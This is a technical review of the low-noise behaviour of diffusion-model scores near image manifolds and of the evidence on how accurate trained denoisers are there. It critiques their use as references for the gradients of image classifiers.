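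## What the true score looks like near the data as noise vanishes

If images lie near a manifold, the direction of the exact score, conditional or unconditional, depends less and less on which images are common as the noise level σ falls. So even if a diffusion model gave the exact score at every noise level, that score would not necessarily become a better reference for a clean classifier as σ falls.

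A two-pixel example shows why. Let all the data lie on the horizontal axis, with a standard normal density along it, and take the point x = (1, 0.01), just off the line. Blurring adds σ² to the variance in both directions, so the score is

(−1/(1 + σ²), −0.01/σ²)

At σ = 0.5 the score is (−0.8, −0.04), which has a cosine of 0.999 with the direction along the line towards its densest point. At σ = 0.01 the score is about (−1, −100), and the cosine falls to 0.01, because the vertical part is 2,500 times as long while the horizontal part has barely changed. At this noise level, an offset of only 0.0001 from the line would turn the score 45° away from the line.

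### Displacement, density and curvature

The score has the same structure near a curved manifold. Let q be the point on the manifold closest to x, and let p₀ be the density of the data along the manifold. For small σ,

∇ log p(x; σ) = −(x − q)/σ² + ∇ log p₀(q) + curvature term + remainder

The displacement term, −(x − q)/σ², is the displacement from x back to the manifold divided by the noise variance. It is normal to the manifold because the shortest path from x to a smooth surface meets it at a right angle. The density term, ∇ log p₀(q), is tangent to the manifold and points in the direction of increasing density. The curvature term depends only on x and the shape of the manifold. As σ goes to zero, the density and curvature terms stay bounded and the remainder vanishes, but the displacement term grows without limit unless x is on the manifold.

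*Provably Learning Diffusion Models under the Manifold Hypothesis* (Huang, Han and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this formula for a smooth, bounded manifold without edges, where the density along the manifold is smooth and nowhere zero. The point x must also lie within half the manifold's reach, which is the largest distance at which every point has a single closest point on the manifold. (The reach of a sphere is its radius.) The paper's noise process also shrinks the images slightly, which introduces a bounded term that is absent when noise is added without shrinking the images.

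The proof starts from the blurred density, which is proportional to the average of exp(−‖x − z‖²/2σ²) over data points z. If the manifold is flat, Pythagoras' theorem gives ‖x − z‖² = ‖x − q‖² + ‖q − z‖². The factor exp(−‖x − q‖²/2σ²) is the same for every z, so it comes out of the average. What remains depends on p₀ in a patch around q about as wide as σ, and approaches p₀(q) times a constant. Taking logarithms,

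log p(x; σ) ≈ −‖x − q‖²/(2σ²) + log p₀(q) + constant

Differentiating gives the displacement and density terms, since the gradient of half the squared distance to the manifold is x − q. On a curved manifold, the points around q are slightly closer to or farther from x than Pythagoras' theorem implies. Correcting for this produces the curvature term.

A circle of radius 1 shows the effect of curvature. If the density is constant along the circle, a point on it has no density gradient along the circle and no displacement from it. Yet the score there has a length of about ½ and points towards the centre, because blurring makes the density slightly higher just inside the circle than just outside. Li and Yao (2026) prove in *Curvature-driven manifold fitting under unbounded isotropic noise* that, for uniform data on a d-dimensional manifold, the score on the manifold approaches d/2 times the mean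 curvature vector as the noise vanishes. For a 20-dimensional sphere of radius 1, the score would have a length of 10.

The score can be perpendicular to the manifold even at a point that lies on it. But Liu, Zhang and Li (2025) show in *Improving the Euclidean Diffusion Generation of Manifold Data* that, at points on the manifold, the tangent part of the score converges to the gradient of log p₀ along the manifold as the noise vanishes.

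These results don't establish how small σ has to be for photographs. In *Diffusion Model for Manifold Data*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) derive separate formulas for large and small noise. The smaller the reach, the lower the noise must be for the small-noise formula to hold. On CIFAR-10, noise of σ = 0.5 moves an image by about 28 units, roughly the distance between a typical image and the average of the dataset, so the small-noise formula probably doesn't apply. At σ = 0.05 the noise moves an image by only 2.8 units, so the formula is more likely to apply.

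### Rounding errors can determine the cosine

Real images never lie exactly on a smooth manifold, if only because files store each pixel value as one of 256 levels. On the −1 to 1 scale, rounding to the nearest level gives each value an error with a standard deviation of about 0.0023. Over the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image, these errors add up to a displacement of about 0.13, almost all of it normal to a low-dimensional manifold.

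Suppose that, apart from rounding errors, CIFAR-10 images lay on a flat 20-dimensional surface, with a Gaussian density and equal variance in each direction. With a typical standard deviation of 0.5 per pixel, the tangent part of the score would have a length of about 0.7. The rounding errors alone would give the score a normal part of length 0.5 at σ = 0.5 and 50 at σ = 0.05. The cosine between the score and its tangent part would therefore fall from 0.82 to 0.014. The training images also contain rounding errors, but their variance is too small to change the result much at either noise level.

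The true surface is certainly not flat, but this rough estimate suggests that at σ = 0.05, a gradient that perfectly followed the density along the manifold could have a cosine with the score below 0.018, the standard deviation of the cosine for random directions on CIFAR-10. Averaging the score over noisy copies of the image wouldn't help, because the average still contains the displacement of the original image.

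This is a problem for how Srinivas and colleagues tested their theory. At low noise, a gradient exactly along the manifold would be nearly perpendicular to the score of any image slightly off the manifold, so a gradient that fit the theory better would do worse on the test. Their choice of σ = 0.5 may have avoided this.

One could instead project both vectors onto estimated tangent directions before computing the cosine. With the 128 directions that Srinivas and colleagues estimated, the chance level would rise to about 0.09. At low noise, an error of one degree in those directions would also leave 1.7% of a normal component in the projection. In the rounding example, that is about 0.9 of the 50 units, which is more than the whole tangent part.

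### Classes on one manifold

If two classes share a manifold, they have the same closest point q and the same curvature, so the displacement and curvature terms cancel when we subtract their scores. The score difference then approaches the gradient of log p(y | q) along the manifold, where p(y | q) is the class probability at q. It is bounded and tangent to the manifold, and a small offset hardly changes it.

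For example, two equally common classes might lie on the horizontal axis, with standard normal densities centred on 1 for class A and −1 for class B. At x = (0.5, 0.01) and σ = 0.01, the conditional scores are about (0.5, −100) for A and (−1.5, −100) for B. The score difference for A is (0.538, 0), as in the earlier example with two Gaussian classes. The gradient of a perfect classifier has a cosine of 1 with this difference but only 0.005 with the conditional score of A. With learned scores, errors in the two vertical components of size 100 could easily be much larger than this difference.

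Srinivas and colleagues argue that Bayes optimal gradients lie along the data manifold. Their proof starts from the claim that the class scores "all lie tangent to the data manifold by definition". That is true of the density gradient along the manifold, but not of the scores of the blurred density, which a diffusion model estimates. If the classes share a manifold, their conclusion still holds in the low-noise limit because the normal parts of the class scores cancel.

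### Classes on separate manifolds

If each class has its own manifold, the closest points differ and the displacement terms need not cancel. Let q_A and q_B be the points closest to x on the manifolds of A and B. The difference between the two conditional scores is

s(x | A) − s(x | B) = (q_A − q_B)/σ² + bounded terms

The leading term points from the nearest possible image of B to the nearest possible image of A, and its length grows without limit as σ approaches zero. If x is itself an image of A, then q_A = x, and the term points away from the nearest image of B. Ganz and colleagues used nearest-neighbour targets that were a crude version of this direction, but with the opposite sign because they pointed towards the other class.

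Suppose the images of class A lie on the horizontal axis and those of class B lie on a parallel line 0.1 above it. The classes are equally common and have the same density along their lines, so only vertical position distinguishes them. The table gives the lengths of the true gradients, which all point straight down, away from B and perpendicular to both lines.

| Noise level σ | Score of A minus score of B | Gradient of log p(A \| x), at an image of A | Gradient of log p(A \| x), halfway between the lines |
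|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 3.8 | 5 |
| 0.05 | 40 | 4.8 | 20 |
| 0.02 | 250 | 0.0009 | 125 |
| 0.01 | 1,000 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 500 |

As noise decreases, the class gradient grows without bound halfway between the lines, but at an image of A it eventually vanishes, because A becomes almost certain much faster than the difference between the two conditional scores grows. *Optimal Denoising in Score-Based Generative Models* (2025) similarly shows that if the classes occupy separate, bounded regions, a denoiser performs as if it handled each class independently, apart from an exponentially small term. The earlier remedy of subtracting one class's score from another's is therefore needed when classes are well separated and noise is low.

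In this example, the correct class gradient points entirely off the data manifold. The claim that Bayes optimal gradients lie along the manifold is therefore false here, and projecting the gradient onto tangent directions would remove it entirely.

It isn't clear which case describes photographs better. Most CIFAR-10 images clearly belong to one class, which suggests that the classes overlap little. But classes that overlap little could still occupy separate regions of a single manifold, such as two intervals on the same line. The difference between their scores would then still grow like 1/σ², but it would point along the line. Real classes probably differ in both ways, so one should measure how much of the score difference is tangent.

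The formula can also fail for scores of the wrong class, because there may be no single closest point. A picture of a horse may be far from every picture of a ship, with two very different ships tied for closest. Suppose the only two ship images are the numbers −1 and +1. At σ = 0.1, moving x from −0.03 to 0.03 moves the ideal denoiser's output from −0.995 to 0.995, which reverses the score.

In a two-dimensional experiment with a learned score, Alieva, Iyer and colleagues (*Support recovery of diffusion models under the manifold hypothesis*, 2026) found that generation took more steps if it started near a point without a unique closest neighbour, and that repeated runs from the same start ended in very different places. Anyone who subtracts the score of a rival class in a comparison should therefore check whether slightly perturbing the images changes the result much.

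### The limit depends on the noise

Noiseless data don't determine class probabilities off the manifold, so they depend on the choice of noise. For convenience, Srinivas and colleagues choose the kind that diffusion models represent, which is Gaussian with equal strength in every pixel. This choice is a convention, and it affects the gradient even as the noise vanishes.

Let A consist of the single image (1, 1) and B of the single image (−1, −1). With equal noise in both pixels, the gradient of the log-odds of A against B points along (1, 1). If the second pixel gets noise with twice the standard deviation, the gradient points along (1, 0.25). The cosine between these directions is 0.86 at every noise level σ, so it doesn't approach 1 as σ goes to zero. Both kinds of noise give a classifier that labels the two clean images correctly, so the data provide no reason to prefer one gradient over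 the other.

The density gradient along a manifold depends less on the choice of noise than the normal gradient does. Liu and colleagues added extra noise in the normal directions to make scores easier to learn, and the normal part of the score then grew more slowly as σ fell. At points on the manifold, however, the limit was still the gradient of log p₀ along the manifold. So for classes that share a manifold, the tangent gradient is a property of the data in a way that the normal gradient isn't. For classes on separate manifolds, anyone who claims that a clean classifier has the "true" gradient also has to justify the choice of noise.

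### Why good samples don't require a good tangent direction

The displacement term leads generated images to the manifold, and at low noise it is large enough to do this even when the density term is badly wrong. *When Scores Learn Geometry* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2025) makes this precise by showing that, in the logarithm of the blurred density, the term for distance to the manifold has a factor of 1/σ², while the size of the term for density along the manifold doesn't depend on σ.

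They consider a generated distribution whose score differs from the true one by at most E at every point of a bounded region. The outcome depends on how E behaves as σ goes to zero:

- If E grows more slowly than 1/σ², the generated data still concentrate on the manifold.
- If E goes to zero, the generated data also have the correct density along the manifold.
- If E merely stays bounded, the generated data can have any smooth density on the manifold.

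In the first example, the true score at (1, 0.01) was (−1, −100). Suppose a model has learned the right line but places the centre of the data at 3 instead of 0. Its score at that point is (2, −100). The error is only 3% of the length of the true score, and the cosine between the two scores is 0.9996, but their components along the line have opposite signs. This model would generate points on the correct line, but centred at 3 instead of 0.

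Li and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis bounds the largest error anywhere, whereas training minimises an average squared error, and that it doesn't track how errors accumulate during generation. Their experiment on an ellipse still supports the general point. They trained a network on data that were denser on some parts of the ellipse than on others, then sampled with its score at σ = 0.01. Even in two dimensions, the samples' distribution along the ellipse differed substantially from that of the data.

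Alieva and colleagues analyze the generation process itself and allow even larger errors. With the usual random sampler in continuous time, generated points reach the manifold if the score error is less than 50% of the true score's length. If the sampler takes discrete steps that shrink by a constant factor, any fixed bound below 100% is enough, and the expected distance to the manifold falls exponentially with the number of steps. These results hold when the error bound applies at every point and noise level, and the data density on the manifold is bounded above and away from zero.

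Such large errors are tolerable because an error of at most half the score's length can turn its direction by at most 30°, so the estimated score still points largely towards the manifold when the true one does. But at (1, 0.01) and σ = 0.01, the bound would permit an estimate of (49, −100). Its cosine with the true score is 0.89, although its horizontal part is 49 times as long as the true one and points the opposite way. Someone using this estimate as a reference would learn nothing about the density along the line, despite the high overall agreement with the true score.

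Training may not correct this imbalance. A noisy image typically lies at a distance from the manifold proportional to σ, so the normal part of its score has a length of order 1/σ, while the tangent part stays bounded. *SSI-DM* (Min, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports this growth along generation paths in a pretrained CIFAR-10 model. Liu and colleagues argue that a squared-error loss therefore favours the normal part, and that a trained model can learn the manifold without learning the distribution on it.

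### Scores and the proportions of a mixture

Low-noise scores also contain almost no information about how common separate groups of images are. If a group makes up a share w of the data and is far from all others, the density within it is w times the group's own density. Taking the logarithm turns w into an added constant, and differentiating removes it. *Learning deep kernels for exponential family densities* (2018) calls score matching "completely blind" to the relative mass of fully separated components.

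The one-number images −1 and +1 illustrate this. At x = 0.9 and σ = 0.3, the score is 1.11 if the two images are equally common. If the share of +1 falls from 50% to 10%, the score changes by less than a millionth. At σ = 2, where the two bell curves overlap, the same drop changes the score from −0.17 to −0.40.

Diffusion models use scores at many noise levels, so they can still learn a mixture's proportions. In *Diffusion models recover accurate mixture weights despite score function insensitivity*, Dennehy, Muthukumar and colleagues (2026) define a sensitivity index for how much the training loss across all noise levels rises when the proportions are wrong. The squared error in a proportion is at most the loss divided by this index. They prove a lower bound on the index for mixtures of Gaussians in any dimension, so a low loss guarantees accurate proportions under mild conditions.

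Dennehy and colleagues also found that some noise schedules reduce the sensitivity and lead models to exaggerate some groups. *A Diffusive Classification Loss for Learning Energy-based Generative Models* (2026) warns that the blindness can persist overall because the loss averages over noise levels at which the groups are still disconnected.

The low-noise score can still be the right direction despite this insensitivity, because the true score hardly depends on the proportions either. But a classifier gradient that matches the low-noise score at every image could be equally consistent with a dataset where white horses are common and one where they are rare. If a diffusion model generates the right share of white horses, it may have learned that share at high or medium noise, so its samples are weak evidence about the accuracy of its score at σ = 0.05.

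## How accurate trained diffusion models are at low noise

The true score of photographs is unknown, so researchers can only test a trained model's score indirectly, one noise level at a time.

### Why low noise is difficult

The score estimate is (D(x, σ) − x)/σ², and dividing by σ² magnifies any error in the denoised image when σ is small. Suppose a CIFAR-10 denoiser is off by 0.001 at every pixel value, about an eighth of the gap between neighbouring grey levels. Over 3,072 values, this error has a length of 0.055. The resulting error in the score has a length of 0.22 at σ = 0.5, 22 at σ = 0.05 and 554 at σ = 0.01. In the earlier rounding example, the part of the score along the data manifold had a length of about 0.7. An error too small to see in the denoised image would be about a third as long as this part at σ = 0.5, and more than thirty times as long at σ = 0.05.

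Training does little to correct such errors. With a plain squared-error loss, a network that returns its noisy input unchanged has an average squared error of σ² per pixel value. This is 1 at σ = 1 but only 0.0001 at σ = 0.01, so the lowest noise levels hardly affect the total loss. *Smoothing the Score Function to Enhance Generalization in Diffusion Models* uses a common remedy, dividing the squared error by 2σ². Leaving the noise in then adds the same amount to the loss at every noise level, 1,536 for a CIFAR-10 image. But an error of length E in the score adds σ²E²/2 to this loss. At σ = 0.01, omitting a manifold part of length 0.7 would add only about 0.00002.

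Accuracy also depends on how often each noise level comes up in training. Karras and colleagues draw log σ from a normal distribution with mean −1.2 and standard deviation 1.2, so about 7% of their training examples have σ below 0.05, and only about one in 440 has σ below 0.01.

The rounding of pixel values in image files would limit even a perfect network. CIFAR-10's grey levels are 0.0078 apart on the −1 to 1 scale, which gives the rounding error of 0.0078/√12 = 0.0023 used earlier. *Two Calm Ends and the Wild Middle* (Dodson, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests denoisers of the type designed by Karras and colleagues at noise levels from 0.002 to 80, so the smallest noise level is below the rounding error. At σ = 0.002, 95% of noisy values are still closest to their original grey level, so the ideal denoiser mostly rounds each value to the nearest level, and the score mainly reflects the spacing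 of the levels.

This effect disappears quickly as noise increases. Once σ equals the gap between levels, blurring has shrunk the bumps in the density to less than a hundred-millionth of its height, so a σ of about 0.008 is a sensible lower limit for CIFAR-10. However, rounding also moves images off the manifold, and that matters at noise levels well above this limit.

### The true score and the empirical score

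A diffusion model trains on a finite set of images, and the exact minimiser of its training loss is the empirical score. For training images μ₁, μ₂ and so on, this is

Σⱼ wⱼ(x) (μⱼ − x)/σ², where wⱼ(x) is proportional to exp(−‖x − μⱼ‖²/2σ²)

The weights sum to one, so the empirical score is a weighted average of terms that each point towards a training image. At low noise, one image gets practically all the weight. For example, if x = μ₁ + n is a noisy copy of training image μ₁ at σ = 0.5, and the closest other training image is 10 units from μ₁, the other image's weight is typically about e⁻²⁰⁰ times that of μ₁. The empirical denoiser then returns μ₁, and the empirical score is −n/σ², which points from x back to μ₁.

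This happens even when the noise isn't very low. For 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, Dodson and colleagues calculate that the original image almost always keeps over 95% of the weight for σ up to about 2.25.

The true score also reflects all the photographs absent from the training set. A network that reproduced the empirical score perfectly would be a poor reference for a classifier, because its score would reflect only the training images.

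*Smoothing the Score Function* measured how closely a trained network's score matches the empirical score. The researchers added noise to 10,000 CIFAR-10 training images and computed the cosine between the network's score and the empirical score. They repeated the test on a model trained on a small set of 64 × 64 pictures, 1,000 of pet cats and 200 of caracals (a type of wild cat).

| Training data | Noise level σ | Average cosine with the empirical score |
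|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.10 | 0.927 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.05 | 0.904 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.01 | 0.738 |
| Cats and caracals | 0.01 | 0.994 |

If pixels run from 0 to 1 here, as in the paper's other CIFAR-10 calculations, these noise levels are twice as large in the units of Karras and colleagues.

The model with the near-perfect cosine is the one that memorised its training data. Of 1,000 images it generated, 128 were at least 1.5 times closer to one training image than to any other. Agreement with the empirical score therefore does not measure accuracy, and very high agreement at low noise suggests memorisation.

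The 0.738 is harder to interpret. The researchers read it as evidence that the network learns a smoothed version of the empirical score, which would explain why it can generate new images. That is plausible, but a perfect denoiser would not reach 1 either. Near a training image, the cosine with the empirical score is the cosine between the noise the network removes and the noise actually present. The noise an ideal denoiser removes is uncorrelated with the noise it leaves behind, so the squared cosine is roughly the share of the noise it removes. For instance, where an image's own fine texture is as strong as the noise, the best denoiser removes half of the noise, and the cosine is √0.5 ≈ 0.71.

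If the CIFAR-10 network were perfect, its cosines would mean that 86% of the noise is removable at σ = 0.1, 82% at 0.05 and 54% at 0.01. These figures are plausible for photographs with a lot of faint texture, but a network with large errors could produce the same cosines. Image size also confounds the comparison between the two datasets. Larger images tend to be smoother from pixel to pixel, which makes noise easier to remove, so the cat model might have had a somewhat higher cosine even without memorising anything.

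### Training images or test images

Memorisation affects a comparison with a classifier differently for images in the diffusion model's training set than for other images. At a clean training image, the empirical denoiser returns that image, so the empirical score is practically zero. Averaging over noised copies, as described earlier, doesn't help, because the denoiser returns the same image for each copy. As a network gets closer to the empirical score, its score at training images gets shorter, and the direction of that score depends more on small errors.

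When a network that has partly memorised its training data denoises a test image, it shifts the result towards nearby training images. At low noise, even a small shift has a large effect on the score. At σ = 0.05, moving the denoised image 1% of the way towards a training image 10 units away adds a vector of length 40 to the score.

Dodson and colleagues looked for memorisation at each noise level. They trained one denoiser on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images and another on 1,000, and compared both with the empirical denoiser for the same 1,000 images. They added noise to test images, denoised them in one step, and counted an output as memorised if it was more than three times closer to one training image than to any other.

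The network trained on 50,000 images showed no memorisation at any noise level. The empirical denoiser memorised nearly 100% of the time below σ = 0.3. The memorisation rate of the network trained on 1,000 images peaked at about 26%, for σ between 1.1 and 5.3, and fell to almost zero at very low noise. Yet 92.2% of the images this network generated were copies by the same criterion.

The near-zero rate at low noise is weaker evidence than it seems. A denoiser that returned its input unchanged would have a rate of zero there, because its output would stay close to the test image. The criterion would also miss the 1% pull in the example above.

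The researchers' explanation is that training hardly covers the relevant inputs. At σ = 0.05, noisy copies lie about 2.8 units from the training image they came from, so a test image 10 units from every training image is far outside the region where the network was trained at that noise level. The network has to extrapolate, and the training loss doesn't measure how well it does so.

The same study confirms that generated images depend little on the low-noise score. When the 50,000-image network replaced the 1,000-image one only at noise levels below 0.14, 91.0% of the generated images were still copies. When it replaced it between 0.14 and 8.4, none were. The reverse swaps gave the opposite pattern.

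The reference fades at training images, which is another reason to evaluate classifiers on test images that neither network has seen. Reporting the denoising error on training and test images at every σ used would also help, because a clear gap would show that the reference depends on which images the model trained on. This comparison matters more for conditional scores, since a CIFAR-10 class has only 5,000 training images.

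### Do models trained on different images agree?

If two networks trained on separate images estimate the same true score, their outputs should match. Pavlova and Wei (2025), in *Diffusion models under low-noise regime*, tested this on CelebA, a collection of celebrity face photographs, reduced to 80 × 80 greyscale. They trained pairs of denoisers on non-overlapping sets of 1 to 100,000 images. They then added the same noise to 200 images and compared the directions in which the two networks in each pair would move them.

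With 10,000 images or more per network, the directions agreed almost perfectly at high noise. At the lowest level, σ = 0.001, the average cosine for the networks trained on 100,000 images was only 0.55. If the errors are independent, the earlier formula gives a cosine of about 0.74 with the true direction. With 1,000 images or fewer, the cosine fell towards zero at σ = 0.01 and below.

The 0.55 shouldn't be taken as typical of low noise. If pixels run from 0 to 1, a σ of 0.001 is below the floor described above, at about a quarter of the gap between grey levels. These denoisers were also trained with the plain squared-error loss, to which errors at such low noise contribute very little. Networks trained to match scores directly still diverged, but less.

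Cosines at noisy images tend to overstate how well the two networks agree about the images themselves. Both networks receive the same noise and are trained to remove it, so much of their agreement is about the noise.

Pavlova and Wei also tested whether denoising brought corrupted images closer to the clean originals. With a network trained on 100,000 images, it helped a lot when the corruption was strong. At σ = 0.05 it barely helped, and at lower noise the result was further from the original than the noisy input. Training and test images gave similar results. An ideal denoiser applied once can't do worse on average than leaving the noisy image unchanged. But the study applied its denoiser repeatedly, which can overshoot even with an exact score, so some of the added error may come from this repetition. The result is still the clearest sign of error at low noise in any of these studies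 of photographs.

One study compared learned scores with exact ones on mixtures of Gaussian clouds in the plane, using up to 100,000 training points. All the networks learned well-separated round clouds accurately. With long, thin clouds, the plain denoiser had large errors, especially in the sparse tails, and score-matching networks did much better. When 12 thin clouds formed a spiral, all the networks moved points straight towards the middle instead of following the curve. So networks can get the direction along a thin structure wrong even in two dimensions with plenty of data. Photographs are presumably harder, although we can't infer the size of the error on CIFAR-10 from a small network's failure on a spiral.

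*Biased Generalization in Diffusion Models* tracked such disagreement during training. The researchers trained 15 models, each on a separate set of 1,024 CelebA images reduced to 32 × 32 greyscale. They compared the outputs of pairs of models at steps 50 and 150 of a 1,000-step noise process. With the usual schedule and pixels from −1 to 1, these steps correspond to σ ≈ 0.17 and σ ≈ 0.52.

The models first became more alike, then began to diverge well before the error on test images reached its minimum. At first, it made no difference whether the noisy inputs came from training or test images. A gap between the two opened after the models began to diverge, and it remained when the test error was lowest. The usual check for copied images found a rate below 0.1%.

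Stopping training at the lowest test error therefore doesn't remove the influence of individual training images, even around the noise level Srinivas and colleagues used. But 1,024 images is a very small set. In a parallel experiment on artificial sequences, the bias was wide-ranging with 5,000 training sequences and negligible with 70,000.

The artificial sequences also had exact denoisers, so the researchers could measure accuracy as well as agreement. With 12,000 training sequences, the networks kept getting closer to the exact denoiser for a while after they had started to diverge from each other. They first learned the coarse structure, which any large sample reveals, and then learned finer structure partly from the quirks of their own training data. Two models may therefore agree most when both are still missing the fine detail. A good reference requires high agreement between models,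 but choosing the training checkpoint or noise level with the highest agreement could favour a score that is too coarse.

### Can the model still recognise the class?

None of these tests involves labels, but the score difference depends entirely on them. Metzer, Elad and colleagues (2026) report the most relevant test of class information in an appendix to *Perception–Alignment Tradeoff in CFG Based Sampling*, a study of classifier-free guidance. They used diffusion models as classifiers to check that the models' conditional scores carry the right information.

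For a noisy image x, the method estimates log p(x | y) − log p(x) for each class y and picks the class with the highest value. The second term is the same for all classes, so only the conditional denoisers affect the choice. To compute the estimate, the method starts at the highest noise level and adds up, step by step, how well the image matches each class's denoised predictions.

The team tested two models, DiT-XL/2 and EDM2-XS, on 300 ImageNet images that the models had not trained on, 30 from each of ten classes, including zebra, volcano and two breeds of cat. EDM2-XS comes from a later version of the design by Karras and colleagues. Both models work on compressed images, so their noise levels aren't directly comparable with a pixel model's, and the grey-level floor doesn't apply in the same way.

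The information an image carries about its class can't decrease as noise falls. Anyone given the less noisy image could add noise to it and use the best classifier for the higher noise level, so the best classifier for the lower level must be at least as accurate. If measured accuracy drops as noise falls, and the drop is larger than chance variation, it must come from errors in the model or the estimate.

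| Measurement | DiT-XL/2 | EDM2-XS |
|---|---|---|
| Best accuracy | 91%, at σ ≈ 0.3 | 89%, at σ ≈ 0.1 |
| Accuracy at σ = 0.01 | 87% | 86% |
| Accuracy at σ ≤ 0.004 | Outside the model's tested range | About 10%, the chance level |
| Accuracy from the density of the clean image | 87% | 84% |

Accuracy was at chance at very high noise and rose steeply as σ fell from 10 to 1. The two models stayed within 6 percentage points of each other down to σ = 0.01, despite their different architectures and kinds of compression. This agreement is good evidence that both capture nearly all the information in the data, at least at the noise levels where the class becomes visible.

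The mild decline in accuracy after the peak amounts to 12 images for DiT-XL/2 and 9 for EDM2-XS. Each accuracy has a standard error of just under 2 points, and picking the best of many noise levels as the peak makes some decline likely. The decline probably reflects model error, but the true decline could easily be smaller than the measured one.

The collapse of EDM2-XS is far too large to be chance. The running total weights each step by the increase in 1/σ², which is about 10 between σ = 1 and σ = 0.3 but 52,500 between σ = 0.01 and σ = 0.004. A tiny error in the denoised image that is harmless in the first range can therefore outweigh everything added before it in the second. Sparse training at such low noise may be part of the cause, if EDM2 draws its noise levels in a similar way to the original design.

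The last row of the table comes from a different readout. A diffusion model can generate images by a deterministic process, which assigns a density to each clean image. Metzer and colleagues computed this density under each class label and picked the class with the highest value. With EDM2-XS, this still classified 84% of 320 images correctly, and they conclude that the class information is still present at the clean end. However, the density also depends on the model's outputs at all the higher noise levels, where the class is easy to recognise. The result therefore shows that the low-noise errors don't ruin every readout, but not that the score at σ = 0.004 points in the right direction.

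The same caution applies to the 86% and 87% at σ = 0.01. Because the total is cumulative, the model may have identified the class at σ = 1, and the lower noise levels may simply not have reversed that result. A comparison with classifier gradients requires the score at a single noise level to be accurate on its own.

The paper also reports that the difference between the conditional and unconditional denoisers' outputs, relative to the noise level, stayed large down to the lowest noise, although the two outputs should nearly coincide once the class is certain. Metzer and colleagues warn that small errors at these levels can't be distinguished from real differences in fine detail, which is one reason they stop most of their calculations at σ ≈ 3.

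At that level, the two models agreed closely. The team used each model to estimate the Kullback–Leibler divergence of each class's distribution from that of all images. The two models' estimates differed by less than 1 for 99 of 100 classes, with a median difference of 0.26, while the values for the ten main classes ranged from 1.1 to 5.1. Near the clean end, the models no longer ranked the classes similarly.

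They also trained small networks on a 32-dimensional mixture of Gaussians, which has exact denoisers, and measured the squared difference between the conditional and unconditional outputs, accumulated over noise levels. When accumulated down to σ = 3, the result was almost exact whether one network or two supplied the outputs. Down to σ = 0.002, a single network was within 1% of the value from exact denoisers, but two separate networks overestimated it by about 10%. This supports using one network for both scores at low noise, although the experiment tested only the size of the difference, not its direction.

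### Which noise levels the evidence supports

The studies use different data, units and criteria, so there isn't one threshold for all diffusion models. The next table gives the noise levels in each study's own units.

| Model | Supported noise levels | Doubtful or unusable noise levels |
|---|---|---|
| Karras-type denoiser, CIFAR-10, 50,000 images | No direct test of direction, but no memorisation found at any level | Below about 0.008, where grey levels dominate |
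| Pavlova and Wei's denoiser, CelebA, 100,000 images | 0.2 to 1, where separately trained models agree closely | 0.05 and below, where denoising barely helps or does harm |
| *Biased Generalization* models, CelebA, 1,024 images | None, if the score has to be independent of the training images | Steps 50 and 150, where the outputs depend on the training set |
| DiT-XL/2, compressed ImageNet | About 10 to 0.3, where class accuracy rises | 0.3 to 0.01, where it slips by 4 points |
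| EDM2-XS, compressed ImageNet | About 10 to 0.1, where class accuracy rises | 0.1 to 0.01, where it slips by 3 points; unusable in the running total at 0.004 and below |

The case for the CIFAR-10 denoisers in the 2023 comparison has to be made by analogy. If Pavlova and Wei's pixels run from 0 to 1, their supported noise range is 0.4 to 2 in Karras and colleagues' units, which includes the σ = 0.5 that Srinivas and colleagues chose. This makes the unconditional score at that noise level a reasonable reference on noisy inputs, but it gives weaker support for evaluating the score at a clean image, which none of these tests did.

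The analogy is unfavourable at σ = 0.05, the lowest noise level in the sweep proposed earlier, because the corresponding denoiser did more harm than good. A better-trained network might do well there, but someone would have to show it. There is no comparable evidence for score differences between CIFAR-10 classes at any noise level. Metzer and colleagues' classification test could provide some if researchers ran it on the conditional CIFAR-10 denoiser and recorded each noise level's contribution separately. Otherwise, a correct answer at high noise could hide errors at low noise.
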